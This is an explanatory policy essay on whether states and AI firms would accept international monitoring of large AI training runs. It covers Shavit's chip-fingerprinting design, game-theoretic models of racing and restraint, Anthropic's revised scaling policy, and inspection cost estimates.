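# The political feasibility of international AI training-run monitoring: what states and firms must gain from it

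## What training-run monitoring asks of states and firms

Training-run monitoring is a proposed way for governments to check how companies and other governments build large AI models. Inspectors would collect information about the chips used to train a model and use it to judge whether the chips' owner had followed an agreed rule. No treaty provides for such checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the international proposals are still at the stage of concepts and early negotiation.

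A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Over many small steps, chips adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A run's compute is the amount of calculation it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on the subject, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

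Computing on this scale is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of now has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that even 10,000 H100s draw about ten megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can spot much smaller sites too.

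The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Most proposals start from the hardware because data and algorithms can be copied freely, without passing through a supply chain that can be traced.

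### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan that later proposals still borrow from. The plan has an inspected party, which must show that it complies, and an inspecting party, which checks. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. The inspecting party may be a rival state or a government overseeing its own companies. Shavit assumes that the inspected party would break the rule if it could still appear to comply.

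Training splits a large model across many chips, so at any moment each chip's memory holds an up-to-date piece of the weights. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would interrupt the run at random moments, copy that piece to the owner's storage and compute a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The firmware would store this hash, the fingerprint, where the owner cannot alter it, or send it to a server that the inspecting party trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

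Logging training runs on the chips requires the chipmaker to write the logging firmware and build chips that reject any version without it. The chips' owner must run the firmware and accept the pauses it causes. Inspectors would have no logs to read if the chipmaker declined, so it has to agree early. Ansari rates the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers.

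Inspectors can learn little from a fingerprint alone, so the owner would keep a training transcript for every run: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. When inspectors found a fingerprint, the owner would have to produce the transcript that leads to it. Inspectors would then repeat a few short stretches of the training, from one saved copy to the next, and check whether their results were close to the recorded ones. Since no company would hand a rival this material, Shavit proposes running the test on a cluster of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The inspecting party would learn whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run had followed the rule, without seeing the raw data.

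The AI company carries the burden here and has the most reason to resist. The two governments must also agree on the machines, and either can reject them as untrustworthy. This is the least finished part of the plan. Researchers had already faked the records in earlier schemes for proving how a model was trained, and Shavit leaves a method that cannot be fooled to future work.

Inspectors must also examine the chips themselves, because a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, though doing so usually leaves visible damage. They would draw a random sample, match serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. One chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, and Shavit gives a formula for how large the sample must be. The inspectors can travel to the data center, or the operator can send the servers to a neutral site with the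 storage removed. In both cases, the operator has to give up the machines for a time and the host government has to allow it, so either can block the inspection.

Sampling only works if inspectors know which chips exist. Governments would count chips at the factory, follow the silicon wafers through cutting and packaging, and enter each finished chip and its owner in a directory, which they would update whenever a chip changes hands or breaks. If parts vanish, the last holder is responsible. No single inspecting party can do this, so Shavit gives the job to a consortium of governments. A state that hosts a chip factory could make the count incomplete by not joining, and a chipmaker could do the same by shipping chips without reporting them.

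The chips used for training also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from training. Until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the inspected party has agreed to have monitored, and the inspecting party has to bargain for the rest.

Later work tries to rely less on the chipmaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks outside the chip and personnel-based checks such as whistleblower programs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enter and leave a cluster, which would move part of the burden to the data center's operator. This method does not address undeclared chips, which the paper leaves outside its scope.

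### What the design cannot reach

Undeclared chips were already a difficulty in 2023, when hundreds of thousands of suitable chips were in use. Many lacked the security features that the plan needs, and Shavit doubted that governments could convert or even find them all. The stock has since grown to about 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million of them with a known owner, according to an Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. They think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is high compared with the cluster of 100,000 H100s on which the database *Compute-intensive models* bases its estimate for xAI's Grok 3, another of the largest known runs. Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are, and the large sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15%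 of them.

Small runs would also escape monitoring. Shavit excluded consumer graphics cards because monitoring them would mean surveilling people's own computers. Data-center clusters become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Shavit assumed that the most dangerous models would come from runs near the frontier, which would need too many chips to hide.

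The growth of frontier training runs has helped that bet so far. The largest finished model in his table of examples, Google's PaLM, took 2.56×10²⁴ FLOP, which he converts to 82 H100s working for a year. Grok 4 took about 200 times as much, or about 16,000 H100s for a year by the same conversion. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a model that needed a conspicuous cluster in one year may fit in an ordinary building a few years later. A regime that aims at a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering its threshold, covering more owners each time.

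Monitoring also cannot recall a forbidden model once it exists. Its holder can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, so inspectors who find the run a month after it ended can identify the violator but do little else. Shavit therefore proposes flagging runs at a fraction of the forbidden size and taking samples continuously. This means more scrutiny of runs that would have stayed legal.

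### Declaration, approval or pause

The same monitoring system could support very different rules. Inspectors could use a transcript to establish a run's total compute, the kind of data in it, the training settings, or the finished model's scores on agreed tests. What a state or company gives up depends heavily on which rule it agrees to.

The mildest rule is advance declaration. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute checks for the notice before granting access. The developer can still train what it likes, but it can no longer keep the project's existence and timing secret, and the cloud provider must turn away customers who have not given notice. Domestic law has moved partway toward this. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained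 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report large runs until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

A cap forbids runs above a certain size, and an approval requirement forbids them until some authority consents. Under either, a company may lose a product that it could have built, and a state may have to let others influence when its industry advances. How much they lose depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list a hard cap on training compute for four proposals, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 would have been legal under the highest cap, using half the compute allowed, but would have exceeded the lowest by a factor of 500. Low thresholds also cover many more developers, though the exact number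 is unknown. Epoch AI's projections count only notable models, and it warns that the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times as high.

An approval rule may also require more monitoring than it first appears to. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors cannot verify compliance while any of a company's compute is unaccounted for, because a forbidden run could be using it. He adds that delaying training runs does not delay research into better methods, so unused improvements accumulate and may produce a sudden jump in capabilities when approval comes, or leak to a rival before then. He proposes that companies report what all their compute is used for, and Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log of every chip-hour by type of work. Such reporting would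 give auditors a view of a company's research and its service to customers, which is much more access than Shavit had in mind.

A mutual pause requires the most from states and firms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop advancing their best models in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training happens only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. The leader has to stop extending its lead, and the follower has to stop trying to catch up. An undetected training run also does more harm under a pause than under a declaration rule, because the other side may lose its position while its own development is stopped, rather than just miss a piece of information.

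A pause in the near future could be even harsher. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is no expert, judges that the tools are not ready and that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise keep complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. Governments would then lose the everyday use of those data centers as well as new models.

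### Whose consent it needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among the checks that need nobody's permission. Inspections need the suspected state to grant access, and checks built into chips need hardware manufacturers to cooperate. The methods that need no permission can reveal a data center but not whether the model inside is permitted, because permitted and prohibited models use the same hardware and differ only in code and data.

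A working regime needs the governments on both sides, the AI companies that keep the transcripts, the chipmakers, and the cloud providers, which are often separate from the AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their compute. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate. Many compute owners that train no frontier models would still have to submit to the count.

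Monitoring may also require governments along the AI supply chain to let a rival's inspectors track chips after they leave the factory. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on securing that supply chain, as Anews reported in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Taiwan and China did not sign. The declaration is about protecting technology and reducing dependence, not giving rivals this kind of access.

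Shavit writes that a regime this complex and costly "will only become a reality if it benefits the key stakeholders" who must implement it. He suggests a benefit for each, such as renewed chip sales to markets that export bans have closed. These suggestions are conjecture, but the condition is hard to dispute because so many parties can stop the plan by doing nothing. His precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors see its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

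He also calls the framework non-coercive, because it needs the inspected party's continuous participation and consent. This is truer of relations between states than within them, since a government can order its own companies to comply and fine them if they refuse. States face pressure too, because a state that refuses will look guilty, as a firm does when it turns away its auditors. Still, no outsider can run the firmware, keep the transcripts or open the building for the inspected party. A one-time benefit at signing would not be enough, because the inspectors return every few weeks and the inspected party can stop cooperating at any visit.

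## Why competitors do not restrain themselves first

Governments and AI companies could limit their own training runs without admitting inspectors. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears what a competitor would do in the meantime. Researchers study this fear with game theory. They list each side's choices, give each side a value (its payoff) for every combination of choices, and work out which combinations would last.

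### Four outcomes and a dilemma

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) opens with a version in which two captured partners in crime can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

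*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, applied similar reasoning to AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, describes it as the first formal model of developers who skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger grows when competitors know too much about each other's progress, which is a problem for any monitoring scheme that would let rivals see how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) then examined how the risk depends on what countries know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be.

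Gan models a game between two countries, a leader and a follower, which each either pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth a further 4. The two split control equally if they make the same choice, while a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country's payoff is the value it can expect to keep, minus 0.8 if it advances or 0.2 if it pauses.

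| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (T): it advances while the rival pauses | (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C): both pause | (1 − 0.1) × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Mutual race (R): both advance | (1 − 0.4) × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S): it pauses while the rival advances | (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A country does better by advancing in both cases, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each, instead of the 2.5 they would each get if both paused. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

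A promise to pause does not solve this, because a country that believed its rival's promise would still gain 0.7 by breaking its own. Monitoring can help: if the country is caught in time, it gets the race payoff instead of the breakout payoff.

Gan chose the values for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide how much survival or control should be worth. The dilemma depends on these values. If control were worth less than 2 instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, each country would do better by pausing, whatever its rival did, and neither would need an agreement.

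*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already described what makes AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety, and its conditions correspond closely to the four payoffs. Developers cooperate more readily when they gain a lot if everyone holds back, lose a lot if everyone races, gain little by racing while others hold back, and lose little by holding back while others race. They also need to trust each other. On this view, some obstacles to cooperation are misunderstandings, such as an unwarranted focus on relative gains.

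*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats that focus as normal in a contest between states. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a measure of how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security for as long as its rival continues. The disagreement matters because the value of control in Gan's game depends largely on how much a government cares about being ahead.

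### Assurance and deadlock

Different beliefs about catastrophe and lasting advantage can turn the same four outcomes into a different game. In an assurance game, or trust dilemma, each side would restrain itself if it were sure the other would too. In a deadlock, at least one side prefers the race even to mutual restraint. Recalculating Gan's payoffs with other inputs, which are no better founded than his, gives an example of each.

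| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock, for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Those in Gan | Advancing alone carries a 40% risk, as much as a race | A race carries only a 20% risk, and the leader expects 90% of control from it |
| Breakout (T) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mutual race (R) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Waiting (S) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
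| Better choice if the rival pauses | Advance | Pause | Advance |
| Better choice if the rival advances | Advance | Advance | Advance |

An assurance game arises when competitors believe that winning alone would be nearly as dangerous as racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach this conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* by starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people expect superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the data centers before the project finished. If the owner lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower, the system would threaten the owner as well. The few people in charge of the system would also gain the same power over their own country that the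 country gained over others.

This argument concerns what governments should conclude if they accept the premise, which Katzke and Futerman do not defend. They also show how easily trust can fail. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it first if the United States does not. A government that cares most about its own survival and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would build it.

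In this case, neither side wants to cheat on a rival that is keeping the agreement, so inspectors mainly have to show each side that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. With the payoffs in the table, a country would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival was pausing before it paused too. That is well short of certainty, but two governments in an arms race are unlikely to trust each other's word that much. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough, so inspectors also have to make breakout unattractive.

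Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a government must think a catastrophe would be before the game changes. Racing in their model carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, a figure they draw from surveys of AI researchers, and they measure the harm against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds:

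- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A less lasting advantage therefore makes restraint easier, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also found.

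Roussel and colleagues believe that people increasingly perceive the danger and that a stable moratorium may be closer than critics think. Their evidence for this is the weaker half of the preprint and consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, including the now-revoked US executive order. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

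*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result from a different assumption. In its model of the AI race, a country that waits does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, because its rival carries on. The expected damage therefore does not affect its decision, and even a government that is terrified of AI still races to build it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire preserves the peace, so it is more willing to wait when war would be more destructive.

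The safety case for pausing alone therefore depends on whether two racing programs are more dangerous than one. In Gan's numbers they are twice as dangerous, so a country that pauses alone gains some safety. If two programs are no more dangerous than one, fear of catastrophe gives a country no reason to pause alone, though it still gives both countries a reason to pause together. The argument applies only to pausing while a rival advances, which verification is meant to prevent.

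A leader in deadlock believes that a race adds little danger and that it would probably win. Gan's formulas exclude this case because they give each country the same share of control in a race as under mutual restraint. The leader in the table gets 2.9 from racing and 2.5 from restraint, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. Better inspections would not change this, because they would only assure the leader that its rival was complying. The follower would get only a tenth of control in a race, which is worth about 0.3 to it, compared with 2.5 from restraint. An offer of restraint from the follower is therefore weak evidence that the leader would also gain.

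A higher risk of disaster can give competitors a shared interest in restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each round is a deadlock, because players get 2 each if both cut corners and only 1 each if both play safe. Cutting corners also adds to a player's own risk of disaster. Once that risk can exceed about 13% over the whole race, both players would do better by playing safe together, although cutting corners still gives a higher payoff in any single round.

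RAND researchers have modeled the race in more than one way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses that game as its frame. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds misuse, misalignment and other risks that accumulate along the way, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The models can show which beliefs would support an agreement, but not whether leaders in Washington and Beijing hold them.

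### Rivals at home and abroad

Companies and governments give much the same reason for not stopping. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay that disputes the usual view of the race, sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will". "They" can be a rival lab in the same city or a program in China.

In February 2026, for example, Claude developer Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This voluntary framework, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording,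 under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoids binding the company in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports and external review, makes recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic kept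 that appendix in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that anyone who had ever believed in the policy would have reason to feel betrayed. Others argued over whether Anthropic had ever promised to stop even if others did not. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and found it strange to assume an unstated exception for when other groups did not delay. The same description had warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on every developer, so that only responsible developers would keep them.

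The critics are right about trust, because a pledge to pause matters most when competitors keep going, and a company that withdraws it then makes its next pledge less believable. But the episode cannot show which game Anthropic is in. A company that expects its rivals to race will race in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a company in deadlock could also use its rivals' racing as an excuse. Anthropic's behavior if its rivals had verifiably stopped would be better evidence.

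Going first did have some effect. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and says the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a framework puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than halting a training run while its competitors continue.

A government could spare its companies this choice by binding all of them at once, but it would then face the same choice against a foreign program. Gan simulates a government that coordinates its domestic laboratories and ignores everyone else. The best policy would devote 0.06% of computing power to making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed, and would leave a 6% risk of catastrophe at home. It would also let the foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months. If the government must keep its lead, the best constant share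 rises to 2.5%, and the worldwide risk of catastrophe is 57%, more than half of it from the follower's program.

A complete halt by the leader buys some time. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it has been making progress in two ways. Its own research continues at the same or a growing pace. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the frontier, and this source dries up as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model the catch-up time is

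ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In the full scenario, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap per month and supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Gan takes both the six months and the 12 months from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them. Nobody has measured that share. In the simplest version of the model, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%. A follower that relied more on its own research would catch up sooner.

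In the scenario, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, the worldwide risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% that a mutual pause of the same length achieves. But the pause uses up the leader's entire lead, and the 29% figure assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, for instance by intervening against the other. If the follower's program runs to its end regardless, the pause only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%.

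Weaker domestic rules can backfire. When Gan leaves the follower out of the calculation, a monthly ceiling on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own program. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. These results come from one scenario with illustrative inputs, but they show why a government may hesitate to impose a rule that looks effective when only its own program is counted.

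*America First* questions whether the United States needs a foreign partner. It holds that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and that coordination matters only if China could overtake the United States. Gan's scenario partly supports this, since the leader keeps its lead while putting as little as 0.85% of its computing power into research. But at that pace the worldwide risk of catastrophe is still 72%. Most of that risk comes from the follower, so a country that is safe from being overtaken can still be exposed to a catastrophe that begins abroad.

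### Koonin's hard constraint

Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that self-interest rules out a comprehensive treaty because states sign agreements and then defect when the costs become visible. His main comparison is with climate policy, where governments missed, revised or abandoned their Kyoto and Paris targets because the costs fell on their own voters at once while the benefits were distant and shared. Restraint on AI would also mean giving up military and intelligence advantages, so a state that complied while its adversaries did not would accept "strategic disadvantage" as well as economic loss.

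He adds that a treaty would burden countries unevenly. Outsiders could see whether an open society was complying, but an authoritarian state could in practice choose whether to comply, so the treaty would constrain the countries that worry him least. He recommends that the United States stay at the frontier, invest in defenses and require transparency from domestic laboratories.

Much of this describes the waiting payoff, which is the worst of the four in every game in the table above. Koonin is right that a government will not accept it for long, but this is an objection only to restraint that nobody can verify. He extends it to all restraint by claiming that AI development gives inspectors nothing to inspect. A credit card and a cloud account may be enough to train a small model, as he says, and he is right that a rented cluster training a model can look like one forecasting the weather.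 But the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can find. His self-interest constraint is therefore only as strong as his verification constraint, which he overstates for frontier runs.

The climate comparison also favors Koonin's conclusion, because nearly every country has to cut emissions and each can leave the work to the others. An AI agreement might begin with two powers, and Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. He also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly all countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Koonin does not discuss the protocol, but his own rule, that nations comply when the burden is small and defect when it is not, leaves room for agreements whose benefits outweigh the burden.

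Part of his argument still holds. He expects the temptation to defect to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war, and Gan's formulas give the same result. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises the breakout payoff to 6.4 and the payoff of mutual restraint to 4.3. A country would then gain 2.1 by cheating if its rival complied, three times as much as before, while the advantage of mutual restraint over a race would grow only from 1.5 to 2.1. For this reason alone, an agreement that suits both sides at first could become much harder to keep.

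His point about lost benefits may be even more serious. Governments that stop AI development give up better diagnostics, new drugs and economic growth, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist the doctors, farmers and businesses who want them. Gan, by contrast, assumes that pausing is less of a burden than advancing. If the burden of a pause on a country were more than 1.7 instead of 0.2, countries would do better by racing than by mutual restraint, even at a 40% risk of catastrophe. The dilemma would then become a deadlock that inspectors could not resolve.

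But how much a rule burdens competitors depends on what it forbids. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety regulation would slow American companies so little that its overall effect on their position in the race, good or bad, is unclear. This argument answers Koonin's warning about ordinary safety rules, but not about a pause. Koonin accepts international agreements on narrow matters, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, where verification is easier and the forbidden activity has few good uses. Requiring developers to declare large training runs in advance is a broader rule, but it leaves the benefits of AI almost untouched, so it comes much closer to his conditions than a pause does.

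## What monitoring costs and who pays

Members of an agreement on training runs may have to give up models they would otherwise have trained, and proving that they comply takes chips, time and staff. Either burden can be large when the other is small. A rule that runs be declared in advance forbids no model but may still require a company to log every run, while a mutual pause would be a large sacrifice even if checking compliance took no resources. In Gan's game, the payoff from mutual restraint is 1.5 higher than the payoff from a race, and the resources spent on checking reduce that gain.

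Spending more on checks can reduce the cost of the rule itself, because governments could then forbid less. A government that cannot tell harmful training runs from beneficial ones may restrict both. Shavit sees signs of this in the US export controls of October 2022, which kept high-performance chips from China partly out of fear that some buyers would use them for weapons or repression.

### New chips or added devices

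The chipmaker pays first, because it must design the security features that make a chip's logs believable. Shavit expects customers to want many of these features anyway, since they also protect expensive models from theft. Nvidia has already used similar firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Monitoring would therefore account for only part of the design cost.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, doubts that the security features in current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Chipmakers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so owners might have to replace the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and replacing the whole stock of 20.2 million chips would cost $606 billion.

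Chip owners would bear this cost unless governments compensated them. The price dates from 2023, and because owners replace aging chips anyway, the extra expense depends on how long the parties are willing to wait. Tighter security can also hurt chipmakers by slowing a chip down or delaying its release. One hardware expert told the RAND researchers that persuading companies to accept these drawbacks is very difficult.

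Data-center operators could instead attach separate monitoring devices to the chips they already have. A network tap copies data that pass between chips, and a power meter records how much electricity they draw. Monitoring every chip separately would mean making and installing millions of devices, while using one per server rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error. Taps between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced connections. Taps between servers are easier to build but capture less of the traffic. Even so, each would copy 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so operators would have to store only random samples.

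Power meters could lead to restrictions on training that cost an AI company more than the operator spends on the meters. Inspectors would use the meters to estimate how much computing the chips had done and compare it with what the company declared. But a chip may do anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of the work it is capable of, so even an honest company might fail to account for all its compute. One remedy is to forbid training software from recalculating intermediate results, which it often does because fetching them from memory takes longer. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a complete ban would make training substantially less efficient.

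### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of randomly chosen chips that inspectors must check in each monitoring period to find at least one from a forbidden run:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect per period.
- *p* is the desired probability of catching the run.
- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP.
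- *a* is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips that the inspected party owns.
- *f* is the average number of fingerprints, or snapshots of the model's weights, that a chip logs per day.
- *T*ₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, and also the time within which inspectors want to catch a run after it ends.

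A run needs at least *H* ÷ *aT* chips, and dividing by *C* gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ) is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance of missing the run every time to 1 − *p*, and the last factor spreads those inspections over the length of the run.

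In one of Shavit's examples, the inspected party owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over a year, this run would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314% of them. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the participating chips hold one after a 30-day period. A single inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. Inspectors would need about 771 inspections a year, or 63 per 30-day period, to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

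The number of inspections needed rises almost in proportion to the chip stock and falls almost in proportion as the training run gets larger. With 10 million chips instead of 100,000, inspectors would need about 77,200 inspections. With 100,000 chips and a run about 13 times as large, 60 would be enough. A violator would gain little by training more slowly on fewer chips, because inspectors would have more time to find them. Stretching a run to 100 times its original length would lower the probability of detection by less than 5%.

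However, the guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice *H*. A snapshot from before a run passes *H* cannot prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. To get the same assurance for a run of size *H*, inspectors must enter half that size in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections. Shavit thinks missing smaller violations may matter little, because extra compute improves a model only slowly.

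Under an agreement between rival states, inspectors would have to treat the world's chips as a single stock, since a government could spread a forbidden run across several companies. Shavit considers a stock of 10 million chips, more than five times the 2022 total, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, again with 90% probability, would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators bring them to a central site, so the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

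The number of chips and the size of training runs have both grown since then. The table recalculates Shavit's estimate for 20.2 million chips, counting each as one H100 and keeping his other assumptions.

| Size of run, *H* (FLOP) | Chips needed to train it in a year | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 1,540,000 | 1,540 |
| 10²⁵ | 317 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,170 | 15,400 | 15 |
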